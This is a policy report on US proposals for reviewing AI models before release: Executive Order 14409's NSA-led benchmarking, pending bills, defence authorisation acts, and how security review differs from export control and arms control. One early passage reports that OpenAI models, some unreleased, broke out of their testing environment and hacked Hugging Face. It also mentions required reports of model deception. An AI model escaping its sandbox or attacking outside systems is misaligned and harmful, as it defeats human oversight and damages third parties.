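# Defence agencies on AI model approval panels: security review and arms control

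## What it means to approve an AI model, and which agencies could do it

In a pre-release review, a government examines an AI model before the developer lets other people use it. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for such reviews and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a central role in deciding which models the government examines. The NSA belongs to the Defence Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. This makes the scheme hard to classify, because a defence agency that helps decide whether a model is released could be checking a product for danger, as a drug regulator does, or controlling a weapon.

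Approving an AI model can mean letting anyone download it or letting an army payroll office use it. The official who approves it may have the power to stop a release or may only be able to give written advice.

### Models and forms of release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use. The same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry, so it is a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. Its uses are harder to check than those of a machine tool, where an inspector can ask what the buyer wants it for. A bank may ask a model to find flaws in its software so it can patch them, an intelligence service may ask about the same software so it can break in, and the two requests may be worded identically.

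Developers release models in three main ways, and each leaves a state with different means of control afterwards.

In a limited preview, a few organisations use the model under contract, on computers the developer controls. The developer knows who every user is. If officials later find a problem, the developer can cut off any or all customers the same day.

With hosted public access, anyone with an account can send requests over the internet, but the model stays in a data centre. There are too many users to vet individually. The company can still tighten its filters, close accounts, hand over logs under a court order or switch the model off, but it can't take back output that people already have, such as working attack code.

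Once a model's weights have been downloaded, no one can recall the copies. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and together they make up the model. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model without going through a company, and can retrain it to drop its safeguards. A state can then only control its own buyers and users and enforce ordinary criminal law. For example, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, a House bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but no American law could take those models out of circulation.

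Officials can revise their approval of a preview or a hosted service, but not of model weights that have already been released. A panel that uses the same procedure for every kind of release is likely to be too slow for previews or too quick for weights.

A review at release also misses anything a model does before then. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* recounts that in July 2026, models from the developer OpenAI, some of them unreleased, broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A release panel would not have reviewed the unreleased models. House members responded with a "kill switch" bill, which would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Such a power could stop a model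 that is still in its developer's data centre, released or not, but it would have very little effect once thousands of people have copied the model's file.

### The agencies

Five bodies come up again and again in the American debate.

The Defence Department runs the armed forces and is a large customer for AI models. The NSA, which is part of the department, collects signals intelligence (mostly foreign communications) and protects the government's classified systems, so it has reasons to want software flaws both found and fixed. The NSA also has an Artificial Intelligence Security Center.

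Two of the civilian bodies are part of the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export control and can require a licence before an item or knowledge passes to foreigners. In 2026, the government applied export controls to two models from the developer Anthropic.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps local governments and the operators of water systems, hospitals and electric grids defend their networks. If a panel approves a model that is good at breaking into such networks, CISA is among the agencies that would have to deal with any resulting attacks.

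### What a seat on the panel is worth

In this report, an approval panel is any group of officials whose findings can delay, stop or set conditions on the release of an AI model, whether or not the law calls it a panel. Knowing that the NSA has a seat on such a panel is of little use without knowing what powers the seat gives it.

A hypothetical panel has five members: CAISI (the chair), BIS, CISA, a White House official and the NSA. A company wants to publish the weights of a model that is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations. Four members think defenders will gain more than attackers and want to approve its release. The NSA thinks foreign intelligence services will use it against the grid within weeks. The cases below keep those opinions fixed and change only the powers of the NSA's seat, from the weakest to the strongest.

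1. Access to the model. The NSA runs the model for a few weeks before release and learns what it can do. It can use the time to warn the people who operate the vulnerable systems. The company publishes the weights on the day it had planned.
2. Advice. The NSA puts its view in writing, and the chair has to consider it before deciding. The weights still go out, possibly with a condition that the chair found persuasive. If the grid then suffers an attack, there is a memo on file, and officials who know that tend to read memos with more care.
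3. Setting the threshold for review. Here the NSA did its work months ago, when it wrote the test that decides which models come before the panel at all. If it set the bar low, the company has to appear. If it set the bar high, the panel never meets. The NSA has no say over this particular model, but it has had some say over every model.
4. Objection with appeal upwards. The NSA objects, and the release stops while the dispute climbs to the members' superiors, then to cabinet secretaries, and in the end to the President. The NSA may lose at every step. The company is waiting all the while, and it may well offer six months of hosted access instead of weights just to end the wait.
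5. A vote. The NSA loses by four to one and the weights go up. Its vote would have decided the matter had the others split two against two.
6. A veto. The NSA stops the release alone. From now on the company has one member to satisfy, and the other four know it.

This order is approximate. An agency that sets the threshold can have more influence over a year than one that casts a losing vote every month, and if the panel must be unanimous, every vote is a veto. Much also depends on what happens when the panel doesn't answer. An agency that is slow to respond loses its power if the model is then approved by default, but can block the model without having been given a veto if the default is rejection.

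Proposals fall at very different points on this scale. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would come close to giving the NSA a veto. As MeriTalk describes it, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defence Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and again after substantial modifications, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would then make "recommendations", but deployment would generally depend on carrying them out. However, if the government doesn't finish within 30 days, which can be extended by another 30,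 the developer may deploy. If the NSA were short of staff, it would lose this near-veto when many models arrived at once.

A draft bill that Anthropic supports would let a federal judge in Washington decide whether to halt a model's release, according to Tom's Hardware. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the developer and its models. The evaluator would have 72 hours to report a danger from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model, if it could cause $1 billion in damage or kill or injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would then take the evidence to the judge. No other department or agency could order a developer to stop, so the NSA could at most advise on the invented panel.

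Senate negotiators were working on a third version in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

As of 1 December 2026, no US statute had created a general approval panel for AI models. The June order didn't create a compulsory one either. MeriTalk notes that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still treated safety rules for frontier models as proposals. The law firm found support for them in both parties, but thought that divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*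 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also described the direction of the new Congress's work on AI as unclear.

"General" is a necessary word in that statement, because Congress has legislated on the models that the military itself uses.

### Approval for the department's own use

Own-use approval is the Defence Department's decision on whether it may buy or use a model itself. It is easy to confuse with approval for release, since the same department may test the same model for some of the same faults, but the consequences are different. On 31 August 2026, after months of security testing, the department added an OpenAI product to its list of AI tools approved for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The testing delayed the staff's use of the product but gave the department no power over what OpenAI sold to anyone else.

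Banning the Department of Defense from using a model likewise doesn't stop civilians from using it. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 (Congress passes one such act a year to set policy for the armed forces) forbids the department to use or acquire AI systems from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, among others, and from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran generally. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case, for purposes such as research or counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

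The next section of that act, available in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), sets out how the department is to judge models in general. It orders the Secretary to form a "cross-functional team" under the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. Its members come from the offices that buy, run and test the department's technology: the chief information officers, the AI chiefs of the military departments and combatant commands, the Joint Staff, the acquisition executives, and the Under Secretary for research and engineering. The NSA isn't on the list, though the Secretary may add other components.

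The team must write a standard framework for assessing the models already in use and guidelines for those the department is considering. It must also match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the use, and develop processes for the "submission, review, and approval of use cases". This last duty is the closest the section comes to creating an approval panel, and it covers only the department's own activities. The framework must include procedures for relying on assessments by other executive agencies, so a test by CAISI, a civilian body, could count towards a military approval.

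The act set deadlines of 1 June 2026 for forming the team and 1 June 2027 for finishing the framework. The Secretary must assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028. A major system is roughly one that has at least 500 users in the department a year and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Systems still in research or testing don't count. The team ends on 31 December 2030, and another part of the department takes over its duties.

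A U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (SAM AI, S. 4656), would add a stricter layer of approval. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 2 June 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. The bill ties approval to how a model is used, so the same model could pass for supply planning and fail for targeting. Its "high-consequence" applications include choosing targets for nuclear weapons, supporting decisions to kill, cyber operations with effects outside the department's own systems, and autonomous weapons. Before any of these goes into operation, an official no lower than an Under Secretary of Defense or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to find in writing that it meets the bill's requirements, which include realistic testing, legal review, a record of known failure modes, and clear procedures for switching the system off.

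Section 5 of the U.S. Senate bill would also require a reporting clause in the department's contracts with frontier developers. A contractor would have 72 hours to report the theft of model weights, and seven days to report worrying behaviour such as deception or a marked rise in hacking ability. The reports would then go to the NSA's AI security centre and Cyber Command, among others. As drafted, the clause covers models that the contractor "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided", which seems to include models the department never bought. If so, a law on the department's own use of AI would give defence agencies something like the lowest level of the release scale, with insight into a developer's models but no power to hold any back.

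Congress hasn't yet enacted the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, so it has changed none of this. A subcommittee text from May 2026, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a framework for getting AI systems onto the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Military approval would then normally come after release, whereas a release gate would require approval first. The subcommittee's summary lists no amendment to section 1533. In the summary of its own version, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposes to put the department's review process for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into statute, with testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. That overlaps a good deal with Gillibrand's bill, but the summary's AI provisions mention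 neither her bill nor section 1533.

The House passed its version of the act on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate had failed a week earlier to open debate on its version, and in mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Senator Tim Kaine, quoted in Defense Daily's *Kaine*, expected the act and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and it starts again under Democratic chairs. Section 1533 stays in force either way. Its next deadline, for naming the offices that will lead on each kind of AI application, is 1 January 2027.

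## How security review, export control and arms control differ

Security review, export control and arms control are three ways a government can restrict a technology it fears. In a security review, the government examines a product before the public gets it. Under export control, it requires a licence before foreigners get it. Under arms control, it agrees with a rival on limits to what both sides' armed forces may have or do. People easily confuse the three because any of them could keep an AI model out of someone's hands for a while, but only arms control restricts the government that adopts it.

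### The definitions

In a security review, a state examines a particular product or release for harm to its own national security. The review can end in advice, a condition or a refusal, and the developer must accept the result. The scheme under Executive Order 14409 is a mild form of security review, but it is not wholly voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's classified benchmark, and they may never learn how their models scored.

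An export control is a rule that requires a licence before an item or knowledge passes to foreign persons or destinations. The United States imposes these controls under several statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The Arms Export Control Act covers "defense articles", the weapons and related items that the President puts on the United States Munitions List. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers dual-use items, which the Commerce Department lists.

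A general-purpose AI model would normally count as a dual-use item rather than a defence item. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2017) defines a defence item as one that is designed or modified for a military application, has no predominant civilian application and no civilian equivalent in performance, and has enough military or intelligence value to need control. A model that most customers use to write letters and software hardly fits this definition, though a version that a contractor had retrained to pick bombing targets might.

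An export can also take place inside the United States. Under the U.S. Code, the Commerce Department must prevent unauthorised transfers to foreign persons both inside and outside the country. A company in California can therefore export controlled technology by showing it to a French engineer in the same office.

The definition of arms control goes back to two books published in 1961. In one of them, *Strategy and Arms Control*, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin identified its essential feature as common interest and "reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies with respect to their military establishments". The political scientist Robert Jervis quotes the passage in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* and points out how bold it was. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow shared some interests, but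 Schelling and Halperin claimed that they shared interests in military policy itself, where the conflict looked sharpest. They named three, in a passage that opens Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009): avoiding a war that neither side wants, lowering the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway.

The other book was *The Control of the Arms Race* by Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in Britain. He defined arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy", according to Michael Krepon's *Hedley Bull* (2012). The restraint could apply to the number or kind of weapons a state has, where it deploys them or how it uses them. Restraint on use is the important kind for AI, because two states could agree on how their forces use a model without limiting who owns it.

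Neither definition requires disarmament. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay from 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that rivals might sensibly negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different ones, and that the result could cost more than an unrestrained policy. He suggested, for example, that the United States and the Soviet Union might each let the other build observation posts on its soil, to give both better warning of an attack. He also did not think arms control depended on trust. Each side would keep to a limit because it expected that abandoning the limit would lead the other to do the same.

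Definitions of arms control differ on how formal the arrangement must be. The U.S. Code defines it as the limitation, inspection, reduction or elimination of armed forces and armaments "under international agreement". Schelling also counted informal restraint. When he wrote, both superpowers had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a signed agreement or any right to inspect each other. He called this a genuine instance of arms control because each would probably resume testing if the other did. The Soviet Union did resume in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. A working definition that covers both views is restraint that rival states accept on their own military capabilities, usually on condition that the other side does the same.

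In everyday speech, "arms control" often means controlling who can buy weapons, a usage that the name of the Arms Export Control Act encourages. The Act governs transfers and does not limit the size or conduct of American forces. Exports by or for a US agency for official use do not need a licence under it. Congress treated arms control as a separate matter, since the U.S. Code requires officials deciding on a licence to consider whether the export would contribute to an arms race or prejudice an arms control agreement. "Arms control" can also mean gun control, and Congress specified in the arms control statute that nothing in it allows an agency to interfere with lawful private gun ownership, according to the U.S. Code.

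### Five tests

The definitions are clear enough on paper, but real measures come with mixed motives and misleading names. Five questions help to sort them.

| Test | Security review | Export control | Arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The developer | Anyone who would pass the item to foreigners | The state and its armed forces |
| Whose misuse does it guard against? | Any user's, at home or abroad | That of foreign governments, firms and individuals | That of both sides' forces, including one's own |
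| Does a rival accept the same limit? | No | No, and the rival is often the target | Yes, formally or tacitly |
| Who checks compliance? | The reviewing agency | The licensing office, customs and prosecutors | The rival, or inspectors whom both sides accept |
| What ends the restriction? | A pass, a repair or an expired deadline | A licence, or removal from the control list | A breach, a withdrawal or an agreed end date |

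Most measures can be classified as security review, export control or arms control by whom they bind and whether a rival accepts the same limit. Other differences, such as who checks compliance, tend to follow from these two. A government can check on its own private companies, but when a measure binds the government itself, a rival won't take its word and needs a way to verify compliance.

Security review, export control and arms control also end in different ways. A security review can end when the developer fixes a fault. An export control loses much of its purpose once foreigners can get an equally good product elsewhere, and the U.S. Code requires the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing whether they can. An arms control agreement lasts only as long as the states involved want it to. Krepon notes Bull's view that no technical arrangement could protect a military situation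 from governments that later wanted to change it.

Sources differ on whether a state that limits its own forces and asks for nothing in return is practising arms control. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron", though it accepts that a state may take a step alone to prompt a response. A Cambridge textbook chapter, *Arms Control* (2011), says that steps can be unilateral if the state is willing to cooperate with others. Both positions require the state to take other states into account, so they are closer than they sound. Japan's post-war constitution, which *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists as a unilateral decision, is better described as self-restraint.

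Senator Gillibrand's bill on military AI would limit what American forces do with a model, so it is closer to arms control than any release review is in terms of whom it binds. But no rival would accept the same limit, and the Defence Department would check its own compliance.

### One model under three regimes

Suppose an American company trains a model that can find flaws in an internet router's software within an hour and write working attack code for most of them. Hospitals in Ohio and ministries in Beijing use these routers. The company wants to start selling access to the model on 1 March.

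In a security review, a panel might test a model in February and order the company to delay its release until 1 June so that manufacturers can repair the worst flaws in their products. American and foreign customers would all have to wait, but the American military's cyber units would have received the model when the panel did. They would spend the spring repairing their own routers and looking for ways into other people's. The delay would make American hospitals safer, but it would also give American forces three months' sole use of the model, so a Chinese general would have no reason to find it reassuring.

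If a licence rule replaces the review, any American can sign up on 1 March, including a criminal. A hospital in Toronto needs a licence, and so does a Brazilian engineer at the company's own head office. American forces can use the model freely. It is difficult for an online service to tell American users from foreign ones, and if the company can't, it may close the model to everybody until it can. The licence rule will then have stopped a domestic release even though no official decided that Americans shouldn't have the model.

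Under arms control, Washington and Beijing agree that neither side's forces will use such models to break into the other's hospitals. The company opens the model to customers everywhere on 1 March. The agreement changes the work of a Cyber Command officer who uses the model. She may still use it to find flaws in hospital routers in Ohio and get them repaired, but she may no longer use it to break into a hospital in Wuhan. Her Chinese counterpart may likewise use such models to protect Chinese hospitals but not to break into American ones. If American investigators trace an intrusion in Ohio to his unit, Washington may withdraw her instructions within a week.

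A government could adopt all three, and each would cover a gap in the others. The review would deal with the American criminal until June, the licence rule would deal with hostile foreign buyers after that, and the agreement would deal with the two militaries, which the other two measures don't cover.

### Allied export controls

From around 1950 until 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep common lists of weapons and advanced goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc without the others' consent. CoCom was international, concerned military power and required every member to give up sales, so it could be mistaken for "restraint internationally exercised".

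CoCom was still export control. Robert Bowie, writing at about the same time as Bull, defined arms control as including any agreement among several powers to regulate "some aspect of their military capability or potential", a definition that Arms Control Wonk reprints. Even this broad definition excludes CoCom, because its members were regulating the Soviet Union's potential, not their own. Members also enforced the controls against their own exporters. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools for milling quieter submarine propellers. Japanese police investigated and a Japanese court convicted the company, while the Soviet Union, which had bought the tools, had no complaint.

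The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, is harder to classify because Russia was a founding member. Its members agree on lists of conventional weapons and dual-use items, but each makes its own licensing decisions. Since 2013 the lists have included certain tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software", which is close to the attack code that the invented router model writes. The members later added exceptions so that researchers could keep sharing information about flaws.

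Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, rivals such as Russia and the United States accept the same rule, but it covers only what they sell to others. Their own forces may keep and use as much intrusion software as they like. Wassenaar is therefore export control that rivals coordinate, though it may serve some of the purposes of arms control by keeping dangerous stocks of weapons from building up in third countries. A similar list for AI models could slow their spread to other states but would not restrict the members' own cyber units.

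### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combines the categories in one text. The five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them but must not pass them on. All other parties promise not to acquire any and accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear work. Suppliers may export nuclear material to those states only under inspection, which is an export control written into a treaty. In return, the states without weapons get a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

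Whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as arms control depends on the parties considered. It meets every test when a state and its neighbour both give up nuclear weapons, because each limits its own military power in return for the other doing so, inspectors check both, and either can withdraw on three months' notice. The treaty did far less between Washington and Moscow. It required only that they negotiate and set no ceiling on either arsenal, so the limits had to come from later agreements. A country outside the treaty may see it mostly as a form of denial. India has never signed it and has long called it discriminatory.

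This mixture was less ambitious than the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 that would have put dangerous atomic work everywhere under an international authority. The bargain in the 1968 treaty has lasted, but it needed both parts, because states that agreed to go without the weapons wanted a promise of restraint from those that kept them. A rule that denied frontier models to most of the world but placed no obligations on the states that build them would copy only the treaty's denial half.

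### A domestic review that carries out a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to make or keep chemical weapons, and requires them to apply the ban to everyone on their territory. American companies that handle certain chemicals must therefore file declarations and admit international inspectors. BIS, which also runs export control for dual-use goods, collects the declarations. To a plant manager, this looks like security review, because federal officials ask what the plant makes and how much, and can penalise the company for not answering.

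It is still part of an arms control system. The United States and other states are obliged to one another to allow the inspections, and the United States has destroyed its own declared stockpile. The U.S. Code's definition of arms control allows for this because it includes "the necessary steps taken under such an agreement" to establish international control.

The AI equivalent of an arms control treaty would be an agreement by the United States and China not to let anyone publish the weights of a model with some specified ability, and not to use such a model in their own attacks. An American panel would then test whether models have that ability. The engineers, computers and test questions might be the same as in a purely domestic review, but the United States would be obliged to China under the agreement to carry out the review, and would also have accepted a limit on its own forces.

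The existence of a treaty doesn't make a measure arms control either. Some of the treaties enforced under the Arms Export Control Act exist to exempt partner countries from licensing, as the U.S. Code shows, which makes weapons trade between partners easier.

### The objection that the categories collapse in practice

People who administer these laws could fairly object that the distinctions are too neat. In the U.S. Code, the policy section of the Export Control Reform Act lists preserving American "qualitative military superiority" and fulfilling international commitments among the purposes of the same controls. The Code also requires the government's compliance report to assess arms control and non-proliferation commitments together, including the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which supplier states coordinate their missile exports. BIS handles both export licences and chemical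 weapons declarations, though in separate offices. Krepon questioned the term "arms control" itself, writing on Arms Control Wonk that arms control had turned into cooperative threat reduction, the practice of helping other states secure or dismantle their weapons, and that the old term might survive only out of habit.

One instrument can serve two functions, but the functions remain distinct because a change in a rival's behaviour can push them in opposite directions. Suppose China broke an agreement not to use flaw-finding models against hospitals. The United States would have grounds to drop the matching limit on its own forces, which would loosen arms control. It would probably also make it harder for Chinese buyers to get American models, which would tighten export control. The domestic security review would go on much as before, since American criminals would be just as dangerous.

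This reply is more useful to analysts than to negotiators. A government may adopt a rule for several reasons and disagree internally about which matters most, while outsiders see only the rule and not the argument behind it. India could recognise a real element of restraint in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still refuse to sign because of the denial that came with it.

### Why the label matters

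Whether a process is classed as security review, export control or arms control affects what the law allows. An export control statute gives officials power over transfers to foreign persons, but not over an American's use of an American model at home. If officials used a licence rule mainly to stop a domestic release, the developer could cite the U.S. Code's policy section on export controls, which allows them only to the extent necessary for their stated purposes and only after full consideration of the economic effects. A panel with real power over domestic releases would need its own statute.

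Arms control has a stricter legal requirement. Under the U.S. Code, only a treaty or further legislation can oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner." A President could order Cyber Command not to attack foreign hospitals and reverse the order a month later, but he couldn't bind the country to a militarily significant limit by executive order alone. An approval panel based on an executive order therefore can't create such binding limits, which is the central purpose of arms control.

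The label also affects who should take part. If the worry is that a model could help someone break into American networks, it makes sense to consult people who know how such attacks work, and the NSA has many. Under the June order, the NSA's director makes the final determination. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses this point because the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. Export control also needs people who know foreign buyers and competitors. The Commerce Department keeps the control list in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments. The Secretary of State has primary responsibility for arms control negotiations.

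The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists five bodies for the benchmark and the voluntary framework: the NSA, the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and the Defence Department. Leaving out the State Department is reasonable for a security review, but it would be strange for an arms control body.

In a security review, a defence agency judges somebody else's product, but in arms control it is among the bodies that have to accept the limit, so a veto would let it block its own restraint. There is still a case for involving it, since Schelling and Halperin regarded arms control as part of military strategy, and Schelling hoped the armed services would support it. But an agency that is very good at judging what a model might do to American networks may still be a poor choice to decide alone what the United States should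 give up.

Finally, rival governments interpret these measures for themselves. Jervis describes a security dilemma, in which a state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, and each side then misjudges why the other is arming. A review centred on a defence agency can easily look like such a step. According to the Congressional Research Service, the June order directs agencies to assess how advanced models could serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the NSA is using the same test to look for dangers and for useful weapons. If Washington presented the review as arms control, that official would expect it to limit American forces, which it does not do.

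Washington could also hold back a dangerous capability in the hope that China would do the same, and get no response because the decision looked like ordinary product safety. Schelling's nuclear test moratorium needed no signed document, but each superpower could detect most of the other's explosions. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so the United States would have to tell China what it was holding back before China could decide whether to match it.

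## What defence agencies decide under the June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets the director of the NSA decide which AI models the government should examine before other people use them. The order doesn't let the director or anyone else in the Defence Department decide whether those models are released. But officials have since gone further than the order's text, most visibly by asking OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 models. Critics on both the left and right now call the scheme a licensing system.

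### Section 3, step by step

Under section 3 of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the Treasury, the Defence Department (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through CISA's director) share the job of designing the scheme. They had 60 days, which ran out on 1 August. They also had to consult the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy at the White House), the President's science adviser, and the Commerce Department, acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI, the government's main civilian tester of AI models, is part of NIST, so its only role in the design is to be consulted through NIST.

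The Treasury, which may look out of place here, must also set up a clearinghouse under another part of the order. The government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure will use it to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Treasury must consult the NSA and CISA on that as well.

The three departments develop a classified benchmarking process to test how good a model is at cyber operations. They also set a threshold, and a model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside the scheme.

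The NSA has more power at the next step. The order reserves the "determination" to the NSA's director. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other people from the Defence Department, but can overrule all of them. Neither the Treasury nor the Commerce Department is on that list.

The order isn't quite clear about what the director determines. The sentence follows a clause about the threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold and someone else could measure each model against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the broader view that the director also makes the final decision on individual models. That reading is more plausible, since few people outside the NSA could grade a model against a classified test. Either way, the director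 has the third power listed in the first section, setting the threshold for review. On the broader reading that power is a little stronger, because the director could decide a borderline case with a particular company in mind.

Developers cannot opt out of the benchmarking, according to Breaking Defense. The order's wording fits that report, since it doesn't call the benchmarking voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the word "voluntary" appears twice in the order, for the clearinghouse and for the framework under which companies share their models. The order provides for sharing the benchmarking results with developers only "as appropriate".

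The framework is the voluntary part of the order. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order requires protections for the developer's secrets during that time, including rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property.

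The order counts the 30 days back from the date a developer gives a covered model to trusted partners, which are organisations that get the model before the public does so that they can use it to strengthen their defences. Much of the press described the period as 30 days before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described sharing models before their release to the public, and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* described submitting them 30 days before release. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 September and uses the whole period. The partners get it on 1 October. The order doesn't limit how long they then have it to themselves, so the public might get it a week later or the following spring, and a company that had planned for a 30-day delay could be wrong by months.

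The order also doesn't require a verdict at the end of the 30 days. Developers don't have to wait for a result or fix a fault, and a bad finding has no consequence under the order. Agencies get only access, the weakest of the six powers, though a month with a model before its release is very useful to an intelligence agency. Semafor's columnist thought this head start was the scheme's real use and could help with offensive cyber operations as well as defence.

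Developers and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are "secure innovation" and better security for critical infrastructure, and an earlier section of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the places that could benefit from covered models. The order doesn't name the agency that negotiates the list of partners or set out a way to settle disagreements. This power is hard to place on the scale because it concerns who gets a model first, not whether anyone gets it. Officials are only advisers if they can do no more than suggest names, but if they can remove names, they have a veto over customers, though not over the release.

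Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises officials to require developers to get a licence, a permit or advance clearance before they build or release a new model. Section 3 therefore gives the NSA no vote or veto over a release, and no right to delay one by objecting to it.

Clause 3(c) protects developers less than it seems to. It covers only "this section", while section 5 leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used such a power to impose export controls on two Anthropic models. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thought officials were effectively running a licensing scheme couldn't sue under clause 3(c) alone. Just Security adds that the clause conceded little, because the President couldn't lawfully have created a permit system without an existing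 statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress.

### A shorter review and an unpublished framework

A leaked draft of the order gave the government 90 days of access to each model. The final version allows 30 days but is otherwise almost the same. In May the White House postponed a signing ceremony. Duque (2026), in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*, describes visible disagreement inside the administration about how far to go, and a final order narrower than many in Washington had expected. Two months is a long time for developers, so the shorter period was a real concession, but it did not change what the government could do after its access ended.

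The three departments met their 1 August deadline, at least formally. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days later that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official told CBS News that the White House would discuss it with industry on 4 August. According to Semafor, the White House had already gone over it with OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software.

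The White House's framework for testing AI models stayed secret through the early autumn. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't released it. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders couldn't answer, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to allies such as Britain, which test frontier models themselves.

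There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on a published test, and foreign services could learn from it which abilities worry the NSA most. But that doesn't seem to justify keeping the rules of procedure secret, such as who can object to a trusted partner or how long the partners' head start lasts. Semafor's column pointed out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. Its author suspected that the government didn't have much to hide yet, because the science of judging whether a model is safe is still young.

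The secrecy also makes the NSA's powers uncertain. The published order indicates that the agency has access and controls the threshold. If the framework also let the NSA ask for a longer partner stage, for example, the agency would move up the scale, and only the participants would know.

### CAISI's agreements and the earlier role of defence agencies

The government was testing frontier models well before the order. CAISI tests them under voluntary agreements with developers, who can release a model whatever the results. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for testing before release since 2024, and that many other leading developers have since agreed to do the same.

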